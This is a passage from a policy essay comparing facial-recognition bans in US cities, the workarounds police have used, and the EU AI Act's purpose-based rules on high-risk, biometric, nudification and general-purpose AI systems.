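This scope clause is a mixed form that defines the ban by technology and limits it by type of actor, since only city departments have to comply. A department may not match faces for any purpose, but a shop across the street may match the faces of all its customers. The EU's AI Act instead restricts live identification in public places when the purpose is law enforcement. The limit to city departments follows from the Board's reasons, which included the threat to people's ability "to live free of continuous government monitoring". This limit also made the ordinance easier to pass, because a city can give its own departments orders without regulating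 businesses. The drawback is that the same search is lawful when somebody else runs it.

### What the ordinance left out from the start

According to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*, the ordinance covers 53 city departments. It excludes federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port, where the city has limited authority. It also excludes the District Attorney and the Sheriff when they investigate or prosecute, provided they certify in writing that they need a specific technology. They must also either explain how the rules would obstruct their work or declare that giving the explanation would obstruct it. The Board may hold a hearing on the certificate but cannot refuse it. Both officials are elected and have powers under state law, which is a reason for deference, but the exclusion lets either office exempt itself from the ban by filing two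 documents.

The rules on information from outside the city have had larger consequences. Departments may generally receive information that private people and other governments collect with surveillance equipment, unless it comes from face recognition or an approved policy forbids it. They may receive a face match only if they did not request or solicit it, and they must log it in an annual report.

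Police could therefore use private cameras as long as nobody matched the faces. In 2022 the Board voted for a 15-month pilot that let police watch live video from private cameras for up to 24 hours at a time, even to investigate misdemeanours, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposed the pilot. The face recognition ban stayed in place, and the police department's rules for the pilot repeated it.

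### The phones

San Francisco's ordinance made it unlawful for the city to keep many of its own phones, because unlocking a phone by face counts as verifying an individual. According to Techdirt's *San Francisco Amends Facial Recognition Ban* (2019), employees presumably broke the law repeatedly until the Board changed it that December.

The drafters made this mistake even though they had thought about phones. The ordinance separately defines "surveillance technology" as devices "used, designed, or primarily intended" to collect or process information that someone could link to a person or group. Departments need the Board's approval for anything that meets this definition, but the drafters exempted ordinary phones, along with radios, email and the systems that control entry to city buildings. The face recognition ban applies notwithstanding the rest of the chapter and uses its own definition,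 which has no such exemptions. Because that definition is based on function, the ban covered phones that the purpose-based rule had left out.

The Board voted 11 to 0 for the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), which took effect in January 2020. It lets a department possess a product with face recognition on four conditions:

- the feature is a standard one that the manufacturer installed, and the product's other functions are necessary for essential city work;
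- the department did not acquire the product for the sake of the feature;
- the feature cannot be deleted;
- the department does not use it.

Before a department buys a product that includes face recognition, it must record in writing that it does not want the product for that feature. The city's purchaser must record that the product is unavailable without the feature. Departments that have such products must certify on their websites every year that they are complying.

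For phones, this exemption fixes a flaw in the definition. Its conditions are too strict for a department to use it to bring in a search system, and the ordinance could achieve its aim without taking phones away from building inspectors. The exemption is slightly too narrow, because employees must still type a passcode. Unlocking a city phone by face counts as a use, even though the match happens inside the phone and gives the government no information.

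The same amendment also rewrote the ban, but this change is harder to call a repair. The June version barred departments from using any face recognition technology or any information from it. The new version applies both prohibitions only to face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". This sensibly makes clear that a clerk may unlock a personal phone by face at work. But San Francisco does not issue a neighbouring police force's software, so on a literal reading, an officer could email that force a photograph and get a name back without violating the ban.

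That reading fits poorly with the rest of the text. If the ban never covered outside matches, the exemption for unrequested matches would be unnecessary. Another clause lets departments receive information from outside surveillance "except as restricted" by the ban, which implies that the ban restricts some of it. The police department also read the ban broadly and told its officers in January 2021 that they could not use face recognition information from outside bodies. A court would probably agree, but the amendment gave the city an argument that it did not have in June 2019.

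The amendment also made it harder to sue. The original ordinance required 30 days' notice to the city before anyone could go to court. Under the amendment, no one can sue over a violation that the city corrects within those 30 days. If the violation is an unlawful phone, the city can return it. It is much less clear how a department corrects a face search that it has already run, though a promise of better training might count as a correction.

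### How Brookline drafted its ban

Brookline, a town next to Boston, voted for a ban in late 2019 by 179 votes to 8, with 12 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *Another town bans government use of facial recognition, cites dubious inaccuracy claim*. The text in the Town of Brookline's *Special Town Meeting Warrant* (2019), the meeting's agenda, starts with almost the same verbs as San Francisco's: obtain, possess, access or use. They apply to a face surveillance system and to information derived from one, and are not limited to equipment issued by the town.

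It then adds two prohibitions. The first, aimed at outsourcing, bars the town from making a contract "or other agreement" with a third party to obtain or use face surveillance on the town's behalf. The second bars the town from issuing a permit, or making an agreement, that authorises a third party to use face surveillance. This would rule out, for example, licensing a company to put face-matching cameras on the town's lamp posts. San Francisco's face recognition ban doesn't address that case because the company is not a city department.

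The prohibition in the warrant makes no exception for phones, so on its own it would have repeated San Francisco's mistake. TechSpot reports that Somerville, also in Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, had already exempted municipal workers' personal phones.

### Searches by a neighbouring police force

The best-documented way around the bans is to ask another agency to run the search. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the Board that two officers had made four such requests between May 2020 and June 2021. Three went to a fusion center, an office that pools intelligence for several police agencies, and one to the police in neighbouring Daly City. The cases were robberies, an assault on an elderly man and a stabbing. None of the requests produced a match. In the stabbing case, an officer later recognised the suspect after three ordinary alerts to colleagues and other agencies.

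MacMillan counts at least five searches, presumably because one of the four requests covered two separate crimes. A department spokesman told MacMillan that the requests violated the ordinance and that the department had not authorised them, but the city imposed no consequences on the department. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2023) noted in its resolution receiving the report that the police were improving training to prevent such requests.

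The dates in the police account are relevant to how far training can prevent such requests. The department first trained officers on the ordinance in September 2020, fourteen months after the ban took effect, so the officer who made the two earliest requests had not yet received training. The bulletin informing all officers that such searches were unlawful went out in January 2021, and the other two requests came five months later.

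Austin, Texas, banned facial recognition in 2020, and its council tried to prevent this workaround by extending the resolution to "information obtained" from the technology. The resolution allowed exceptions only for imminent danger, with the city manager's approval. MacMillan found that Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches between May 2022 and January 2024 from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander had an account with Clearview AI, whose database holds billions of images taken from the web. Austin officers explicitly asked for the search in at least six cases, and Leander supplied results without a clear request in at least seven others. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin units shared his name as the person to contact. Some of the searches appear to have produced hits, and prosecutors charged a man after one officer wrote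 back, "That's him! Thank you very much".

The Austin resolution already covered these searches, so better wording would not have changed much. The problem was that hardly anyone knew about them. Police treat a match as a lead and rarely mention it in reports, and prosecutors in most places have no duty to tell a defendant about it. MacMillan needed public records requests and confidential sources to find the 13 searches.

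San Francisco's rule on unrequested information is harder to apply to "be on the lookout" fliers. Chesa Boudin, a former district attorney there, told MacMillan that the police commonly sent other agencies these fliers with a suspect's picture, knowing that some might run it through their own software and send back a name. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Whether or not Boudin is right about the police's intentions, the fliers are lawful, and the fusion center's director said that his analysts pass on a lead whenever they get a hit. A department under a ban could also hardly avoid learning some names from other agencies' searches. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reports that when the FBI asked for help naming the people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, Miami's police had two detectives run the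 faces through Clearview.

In Pittsburgh, council member Ricky Burgess warned colleagues in 2020 that their ban was "simply for window dressing", because the city's police worked with state agencies that the council did not control.

Secure Justice, a nonprofit that monitors police surveillance, sued San Francisco in 2024. Its complaint alleges 42 failures to give the notice that the ordinance requires and treats the outsourced searches as violations of the ban, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025). The case was still pending in July 2026 (48 Hills, 2026) and could decide what "City-issued" means.

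### A private camera network in New Orleans

In New Orleans, the outside party is not a police force. The city began installing its own crime cameras in late 2017 under a $40 million safety plan. The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched*, based on a year of reading city documents, describes the result as a patchwork that several departments, semi-independent agencies and private nonprofits maintain.

In December 2020 the council banned police use of face recognition. In July 2022, with crime rising, it voted 4 to 2 to let police use the technology in investigations of violent crime, on condition that they report their searches to the council. Under those rules, an officer investigating a crime can use a picture of a suspect to find out who the suspect is.

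Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, placed cameras on homes and businesses. More than 200 of the cameras could match the faces of passers-by against a list of wanted people, and an app sent the location of each match to police officers' phones. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that police had received these alerts since early 2023 and that the network had played a part in at least 34 arrests. The New Orleans police superintendent had paused the automatic alerts that April, after the newspaper began asking about them.

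The police did not own the cameras, the software or the watchlist. If a ban covered only obtaining or using the technology, police could argue that they were merely getting tips from citizens. Wording like San Francisco's original text or Brookline's makes that argument harder, because it also covers information obtained from the technology. San Francisco's exemption for unsolicited matches would not protect the officers, since an officer who installs an app to receive alerts has solicited them. Brookline's permit rule would not restrict these cameras, because a camera on a private house needs no permission from the town to match faces.

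### Replacement and expiry

In 2021 Virginia's legislature passed one of the strictest state laws on face recognition, which barred local police from using it unless the legislature authorised it first. A year later it replaced that law with one that lets police use the technology under conditions. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, a Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, reports that the replacement bars real-time surveillance and does not allow a match to serve as probable cause in a warrant application. Misuse can be a misdemeanour. The software must do well in the US government's accuracy tests, a condition that an industry lobbyist called the first of its kind in the nation. Lashrecse Aird, the former delegate behind the 2021 law, said that companies wanted a model to defeat bans across the country. She said they believed that the replacement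 "ensures greater accountability", but added, "I don't know".

A federal accuracy test addresses only one of the objections to face recognition. The preamble to the City of Somerville's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville* (2019) objects that the software misidentifies women, young people and people of colour more often, that many of the databases behind it carry racial and other biases, and that widespread use amounts to making everyone carry and display photo identification at all times. More accurate software weakens the objection about errors but strengthens the one about identification, because it can track everyone more reliably. If legislators justify a ban mainly by error rates, the industry can argue for repeal once the software improves.

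Even for accuracy, the choice of test matters because matching depends heavily on picture quality, and a still from a shop's security camera may be much worse than a test image. Washington state's law requires agencies to run their own tests in operational conditions.

Other bans expired because they included an end date. Baltimore's council passed one in 2021 that was nearly the reverse of San Francisco's. It applied to businesses and residents as well as city agencies, but not to the police, which the state then controlled. It exempted systems that control access to a building or device, so people could still unlock their phones with their faces. The ordinance was set to expire on 31 December 2022 unless the council renewed it, and the council did not.

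A California law barred police from using face recognition with body-worn cameras for three years, from January 2020 to the start of 2023. The law had an effect in San Diego, where a police department order, *Use of Facial Recognition Devices* (2019), told officers to stop using the face recognition application on their work phones.

Paul Ohm argued that technology-specific rules expire on their own, an argument Crootof and Ard developed. It assumed that a rule ends when its technology does, but police departments still wanted to use facial recognition when these rules ended.

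### Searching for people without their faces

Software can also find a person in video by features other than the face. Veritone, an American company, sells a tool called Track that searches footage by body size, hair, clothing and accessories. *MIT Technology Review* reported in May 2025 that about 400 customers were using it, including police departments and universities, and that Veritone's chief executive had described it as a way to help investigators who are not allowed to track faces. An officer looking for a suspect with a red jacket and a green bag can follow that person from camera to camera, and may learn the person's name by seeing which house they enter.

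Searching for a person by clothing or gait is lawful under San Francisco's definition of face recognition, because neither process is based on the face. Clothing is an imperfect substitute, since people can change what they wear and a search by clothing does not produce a name from a database. It may still be good enough for following a known suspect or one participant in a demonstration.

Police can trace a number plate to a name through the vehicle register. The San Francisco Police Department lists automated plate readers first in its inventory of surveillance tools and uses a Flock Safety system to search past sightings. The department can learn that a particular car was outside a clinic on a given day without using facial recognition, though it doesn't learn who was driving.

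A ban can also cover technologies that could substitute for face recognition. New Orleans's 2020 ordinance banned face recognition and "characteristic tracking", meaning software that follows people or vehicles by traits such as clothing, size or colour. The council largely undid both bans in 2022.

### Which bans lasted

San Francisco's ban was still in the San Francisco Administrative Code in November 2025, six years after it passed, and Brookline, Somerville, Cambridge and Boston also kept theirs into 2025. These laws all define the technology by function, without naming products. They bind the government but not businesses, so shops and landlords had little reason to campaign for repeal. They cover information as well as equipment, though some do so more strictly than others.

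None of this explains very well why the bans survived, because the New Orleans ban had all of it, plus a wider definition, and lasted only 19 months. Politics made the difference there. Expiry dates were the only drafting choice that clearly ended bans.

Officers can also ignore a ban that remains law. ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco* credits the city's ban with stopping police from scanning marchers' faces and logging their identities, as happened in New York, even though officers had watched the marches through cameras without the Board's permission. That is plausible and would be an important success, but the police department's own account shows that an officer sought face searches twice in May 2020, so the ban was not stopping everyone at the time. The bans probably did make searches harder. Without one, a San Francisco officer might have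 searched a mugshot database from a desk, as the 2019 trial was meant to allow. Instead, an officer had to email a contact elsewhere, and few searches are known.

### Approval rules for surveillance technology

San Francisco's second definition, which is based on surveillance purpose, covers most of the substitutes. The city modeled its ordinance on one Berkeley passed in 2018. A department that wants a surveillance tool must publish an impact report and propose a policy for using the tool. After a public hearing, the Board decides whether the benefits outweigh the costs. The table applies San Francisco's two definitions to the same tools.

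| Tool | Face recognition ban (function) | Approval rule (surveillance purpose) |
|---|---|---|
| City phone that unlocks by face | Covered; since 2020 a department may keep the phone but not use the feature | Exempt |
| Door that opens to an employee's face | Covered | Exempt |
| Mugshot search by face | Covered | Covered, but the ban forbids it anyway |
| Number-plate reader | Not covered | Covered by name |
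| Video search by clothing | Not covered | Covered on a natural reading |
| Police drone without face matching | Not covered | Covered until 2024, then exempt |

In these cases, the purpose-based definition fits the concern about monitoring much better, because it excludes the phone and the door but covers the plate reader and the clothing search. Its effect is weaker, though, because it requires approval for the technologies it covers rather than banning them. Implementation has also been slow. In February 2023 the police department reported that more than forty technologies had been approved or were awaiting approval, and it had filed annual surveillance reports for the previous year on two of them, plate readers and gunshot detectors.

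The approval rule has proved easier to loosen than the ban. The police used to need the Board's approval before using a new surveillance tool. In March 2024 the city's voters passed Proposition E, which exempted police drones and public safety cameras from the rule. It also lets the police use other new tools for a year before proposing a policy to the Board, and continue after that unless the Board passes an ordinance to stop them. For example, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices* (2026) covers devices that fire a GPS tag at a fleeing car. The police began a pilot with them in October 2024, more than 17 months before the Board approved the policy in April 2026.

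Proposition E did not change the face recognition ban. Police still cannot use a new tool that matches faces, but they can use one that matches jackets for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

In October 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey, a former police spokesman, proposed that only the district attorney and the city attorney should be able to enforce the ordinance, complaining of "baseless but costly lawsuits". 48 Hills objected that both offices have a conflict of interest, since one works with the police and the other represents them in court. EFF argued that private lawsuits are essential because officials who are supposed to police other officials rarely have the resources to do it. The outsourced searches support EFF's view, because the city did not penalize the police department and the only court challenge came from a nonprofit.

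In July 2026 the Board voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page ordinance to streamline the city's codes, including a provision that changes the audit of surveillance technology from every year to every five years, Mission Local (2026) reported. Supervisor Jackie Fielder, who voted against it, called the frequency of the audit "crucial to honoring civil liberties". The outsourced face searches show why outside checks matter. According to the complaint that 48 Hills quotes, Secure Justice received documents in 2021 confirming that the police had outsourced such searches, and the police department's own report to the Board followed in February 2023. With audits five years apart, an independent check on whether departments' reports are complete may come years late.

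The plate readers have already caused the kind of harm the approval rule was meant to prevent. San Francisco and Oakland police shared plate data with federal agencies, apparently violating a state law that limits such cooperation, according to The Voice of San Francisco. In September 2026 San Francisco decided to keep its Flock cameras and tighten the rules for using them (KQED, *San Francisco Keeps Its Flock Cameras, With New Restrictions*, 2026). Writing for EFF, Alajaji, Schwartz and Hamid (2026) argued in *While the Country Rejects ALPR Mass Surveillance, SF Settles for Weak Safeguards* that the cameras endanger residents and that the new safeguards fall short.

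## Definition by purpose: the EU's lists of banned and high-risk uses

San Francisco's approval rule applied to tools with a surveillance purpose. The EU's AI Act applies the same approach across the whole economy. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as scoring borrowers or evaluating students, and the Act attaches strict duties to them. Most other AI systems have few duties, however sophisticated they are, so the duties that apply to a system depend largely on who decides its purpose.

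### Who states the purpose

The provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market, makes that decision first. Article 3(12) defines the "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The evidence of that intent is the provider's instructions, sales and promotional material, and technical documentation.

The concept comes from product safety law. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, illustrate it with geotextiles, permeable fabrics that engineers use to reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer must meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams.

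A purpose stated in this way is easy to check, because an inspector can read a brochure before anybody has used the product. It also means that a provider does not have to answer for every unexpected use by its customers. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses that a provider can predict but that fall outside the intended purpose.

The provider also has a reason to leave risky uses out of its documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to limit this. Under the draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. A company that labels its essay-marking tool "for practice only" would still be selling a high-risk system if its advertising showed a teacher entering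 the scores as final grades.

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI systems were due by 2 February 2026 (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), and it published the draft in May. Like its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, they are not binding. They apply only to systems that meet that definition.

### From a purpose to a set of duties

Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It covers only the specific uses listed under each area. The education uses are deciding who gets into a school or course, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education suits someone, and detecting cheating in tests. Software that draws up a school's timetable is not on the list.

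If the purpose matches an entry, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, document the design and make sure that people can oversee the system. It must then certify that the system complies. Only the biometric systems in Annex III may need an outside body to check compliance. Providers of the other Annex III systems do the check themselves. These duties now start in December 2027.

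A second route to high-risk status covers AI systems that are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined that term in July 2026. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, so software that shortens the wait for a lift does not qualify. The Council's presidency wanted the revision to "clearly reduce the number of AI systems" on this route. But a component still counts, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger people, a test that Annex III lacks. Lift software that could open the doors between floors would therefore be high-risk even if its maker intended only to save time.

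### The exit in Article 6(3)

A system can match an entry in Annex III and still escape the duties. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It has to meet at least one of four conditions, which a recital illustrates:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates among job applications.
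- It improves something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a document.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. The example is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher strayed from their usual grading pattern.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating files.

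No system that profiles people can use this exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law: automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their finances, behaviour or performance at work. The bank's scorer does this, so it stays high-risk if it is an AI system.

The European Commission interprets profiling broadly. For example, it says that software does profiling if it assigns children to schools based on factors such as whether a sibling already attends and how far the family lives from the school. Such software therefore does not qualify for the exemption from high-risk status, although much of its work is logistics. On this reading, even the recital's example of software that analyses how a teacher grades may not qualify, because it evaluates the teacher's performance at work. The exemption would then mainly cover tools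 that handle documents.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt from the high-risk duties, and nobody reviews that decision before the system goes on the market. The provider must write down its assessment beforehand, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can fine a provider if they later find that it misclassified a system to avoid the duties. The public can consult most of the database, but not the section for systems used in policing, migration and border control.

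### Where the exit came from

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such exemption. It classified every listed system as high-risk, so a program that removed duplicate job applications could have faced the same duties as one that rejected applicants. Supporters of an exemption wanted to spare trivial cases, which fits Schauer's point that a general rule will cover some harmless cases.

In December 2022, the Council added what the European Parliament's summary of the negotiations calls a "horizontal layer", which exempted a system from the high-risk category if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause significant risk. Parliament's version of June 2023 made significant risk part of the test itself, but a provider that thought its system posed no such risk had to notify the national regulator, which then had three months to object. The final Act kept the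 significant-risk test but dropped the regulator's chance to object before the system went on sale.

Euractiv reported in October 2023 that Parliament's own legal service had criticised a draft of the exit during the negotiations, because the lawyers thought it left too much to the provider's judgement at the expense of legal certainty. The four conditions and the profiling rule make the final text more definite than a bare test of significant risk. The objection still applies to the procedure, though, because the provider decides whether its own system may leave the list and saves money if it does.

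Registration is the main check on that decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing it for these systems as part of the Digital Omnibus. Providers would have kept their assessments on file and shown them to authorities only on request, so an authority would have had to know that a system existed before it could ask for the file. The EU's legislators kept the registration requirement, describing it as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but reduced the information that providers must submit.

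Nobody can yet count how many listed systems Article 6(3) will exempt from the high-risk category, because the classification rules do not apply until December 2027. Renda and Engler cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten AI systems would be high-risk, but it does not cover how many would be exempt. Once providers have registered their exempt systems, the register should give the first real figure, though it will miss systems whose providers wrongly decide that they were never on the list.

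### The ban on live biometric identification

Article 5 bans police from using "'real-time' remote biometric identification systems in publicly accessible spaces", with exceptions. Almost every word narrows it.

The EU ban covers only the use of such a system, so a company may develop and sell one, and a police force may own one. San Francisco's ban also covers obtaining and retaining the technology.

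*Biometric identification* means establishing who someone is by comparing their bodily or behavioural features with those in a database. Gait and voice count as well as faces, so this part of the definition is wider than San Francisco's. The ban does not cover verification, which is checking that someone is who they claim to be, so it never applied to police phones that unlock by face, as San Francisco's ban at first did. Searching for a red jacket is not covered either, because clothing is not a bodily or behavioural feature.

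The word *remote* restricts the ban to systems that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. A suspect who presses a finger on a scanner at a police station is actively involved, so the ban does not cover that scanner.

The most important term in practice is *real-time*, which means that the system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay. The definition includes "limited short delays", so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify how long these can be. In its 2025 guidelines on banned practices, the Commission suggested that a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place. Running the same footage through the same software the next morning is therefore lawful under Article 5. It is a high-risk use, and police hunting a particular suspect must request authorisation within 48 hours.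 They do not need authorisation to make a first identification from facts directly linked to the crime. The face searches that San Francisco officers sent to other agencies would mostly be of this kind.

A *publicly accessible space* is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, even if it is privately owned or requires a ticket. The term covers shops, stations and stadiums, but not staff-only workplaces, prisons, border control areas or websites.

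Finally, the ban covers only use for *law enforcement*, by the authorities or on their behalf. A supermarket that compares its customers with a list of known shoplifters for its own protection is outside the ban, though data protection law may well forbid it. Intelligence services are also outside the ban, under the Act's exclusion for national security. A private network that sends alerts to police, as Project NOLA did in New Orleans, would be a hard case, because the ban applies only if the network scans on the police's behalf rather than on its own initiative.

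The exceptions then readmit some live identification in public places. Police may use it where strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find suspects in sixteen kinds of crime, including murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

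These exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law allowing them. In those countries the ban works more like a system of warrants, because a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start at once and request approval within 24 hours. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, but to find one suspect in a station, it must scan everybody who walks past.

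### The ban on "nudification"

The Digital Omnibus added a second kind of ban to Article 5. It covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, including "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude. It also covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

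The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records that both sides wanted the prohibitions "framed narrowly", so that they would not cover harmless systems. The legislators did this mainly by describing the prohibited output in detail. The ban on non-consensual images, for example, applies only if the image is realistic, which excludes cartoons, and shows an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations are lawful if they expose nothing intimate or if the person consents. Brightening an existing nude photograph does not count as manipulating it, because it does not expose the person further.

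The recitals exclude realistic, partly nude pictures from the ban if they do not reveal intimate parts. The ban therefore does not forbid an app that redraws a colleague in swimwear without her consent, though this can humiliate her.

The ban is broader for providers than for users, because it covers what a system can do as well as its intended purpose. A provider may not sell a system intended to make such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, unless reasonable safeguards reliably prevent this. A general image generator that nobody designed for nudes can therefore be illegal if it produces them on request. Users are covered only if they use a system in order to make the material. The Act does not regulate people who do so as a purely private activity, although criminal law may. In practice, the ban works mostly by restricting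 the companies that offer the tools.

| | Live biometric identification | Nudification |
|---|---|---|
| Banned acts | Use | Putting on the market, putting into service, use |
| Who must comply | Police and those acting for them | Providers and professional users |
| What narrows the ban | Timing, distance, place, purpose | Realism, identifiable person, exposure, consent |
| System built for many purposes | Lawful except in the banned use | Illegal to sell without reasonable safeguards |
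| What remains possible | Three listed aims, with national law and approval | Depictions with consent; some emergency medical uses |

Under the nudification ban, whether a company may sell a system built for many purposes depends on what the system can do and how its maker has restricted it. By the time they wrote the ban, legislators had learned that such systems are hard to define by purpose.

### The teacher's chatbot

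Suppose a teacher pastes thirty essays into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for grades. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists evaluating learning outcomes as a high-risk use. Whether the chatbot is a high-risk system, and who is responsible for it, depends on documents the teacher has probably never read.

If the chatbot's maker presents it as an assistant for almost everything and does not consistently rule out grading, its intended purpose under the European Commission's draft guidelines includes high-risk uses, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The chatbot is then high-risk, its maker has the provider's duties, and the school, which uses the system, has the lighter duties of a deployer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the draft the same way and applies it to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

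The draft stretches the Act's definition. The Act covers the use that the provider intends and excludes foreseeable misuse, whereas the draft counts some foreseeable uses as intended because nobody excluded them. The draft would also make nearly every popular chatbot high-risk for hiring, lending and policing at once, though the makers could easily avoid this by clearly excluding those uses in every document.

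If the maker does so, the chatbot is no longer high-risk. But under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The teacher, or more likely the school, could then have to document and certify a product that neither of them built. The original provider must normally help the new one and hand over its documentation, but not if it clearly specified that its system was not to become high-risk. The maker's disclaimer would therefore also leave the school without the information it needs.

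It is uncertain whether a few prompts count as changing a system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. The exemption in Article 6(3) might help a teacher who grades the essays first and asks the chatbot only to look for inconsistencies, unless that check profiles the pupils.

Boine and Rolnick explain why the high-risk duties fit general-purpose models badly. A high-risk provider must manage risks from the design stage and use data suited to the people on whom the system will be used. Those rules assume that the provider chooses a purpose and then builds a system for it, but a general-purpose model is built before its uses are chosen. Even its maker may not know what it can do. Boine and Rolnick cite researchers who used a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, although the model was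 not built for that. A maker of geotextiles can produce one fabric for roads and another for dams, but the maker of a general-purpose model cannot prepare for every use because there are too many.

They expected some users to ignore the law, some to keep such systems out of high-risk work, and some to try to comply, which would require access to training data and probably further training of the model. They thought schools and local authorities were unlikely to try to comply.

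There are early signs of both compliance and neglect. *Autonomous LLM-generated Feedback for Student Exercises in Introductory Software Engineering Courses* (2026) describes a feedback tool, built on a large language model, that its developers treated as high-risk even for voluntary exercises. They removed names and student numbers before sending answers to the model. Few teachers who use a chatbot on their own initiative are likely to do the same. In the Times Higher Education article *Looming EU AI act could force universities to 'change everything'*, an expert, Jørgensen, said that academics sometimes grade with AI without any oversight from their institution. He doubted that the big language models meet the Act's criteria, because of their training data and lack of transparency, and said that when teachers assess with ChatGPT, "there is a risk that it is illegal".

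### Why models got rules of their own

OpenAI had already released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act. In the August 2021 consultation, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, and others warned that the proposal did not deal with such models, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*.

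The Council took three positions on general-purpose systems in a year, as Boine and Rolnick recount. Its November 2021 draft treated these systems as having no intended purpose, so selling one triggered no duties, and anyone who used it for a high-risk purpose became the provider. In May 2022 the French presidency reversed this. Providers of systems that might serve high-risk uses would have most of the high-risk duties unless their instructions excluded those uses. Boine and Rolnick expected that providers would have excluded them. In November 2022 the governments agreed to apply some of the duties later, through a further legal act that would set the details.

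Five days after that compromise, OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). *ChatGPT and the AI Act* argued that a system with no intended purpose and so many users was hard to sort into high-risk or other categories. Parliament had not yet adopted its position. When it did, in June 2023, it proposed duties for the makers of "foundation models", which developers can adapt to many tasks. The makers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data and register the model, whatever anyone later used it for.

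The final Act kept the idea and changed the term to "general-purpose AI model". The maker must document the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Makers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute have further duties. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes these rules as a parallel regime added to a framework built around the context of use, and as a significant shift away from technology neutrality.

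The new rules address the objection that a general model can cause harm outside any listed use. Boine and Rolnick mention a radio host whom ChatGPT falsely accused of embezzlement, a harm that no entry in Annex III would have covered. The rules help the teacher less, because the information goes to companies that build the model into their own systems, and a teacher who types essays into a finished chatbot is probably not one of them.

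### Changing the list

The Commission can add, change or remove uses in Annex III by delegated act, the procedure that the 2021 proposal would have used for the list of techniques. It can also change the four conditions in Article 6(3). It must review every year whether Annex III needs changing.

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if the use belongs to one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. It could probably add another kind of exam software, but a chatbot sold as a companion for lonely people fits none of the eight areas, so covering it would take new legislation. The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It cannot amend Article 5, so the nudification ban needed an act of Parliament and the Council.

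The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the list of high-risk uses yet. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 describe the power but mention no changes already made. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, the Commission has also had little practical experience with the list to justify a change.

Renda and Engler had favoured delegated acts because amending the Act could take years. But the Digital Omnibus went through the ordinary legislative route in less than eight months from proposal to adoption, and the nudification ban was added during the negotiations. That speed may be hard to repeat, because the governments wanted the bill finished before August 2026, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun, and few amendments to Annex III will have such a deadline.

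## Definition by role in a decision: laws on automated decisions

The teacher's chatbot is hard to place under the EU's AI Act because its maker's stated purpose may have little to do with how the teacher uses it. Laws on automated decisions instead list decisions that matter greatly to people, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or a public service, and cover any tool that helps make one, from a neural network to a simple points table.

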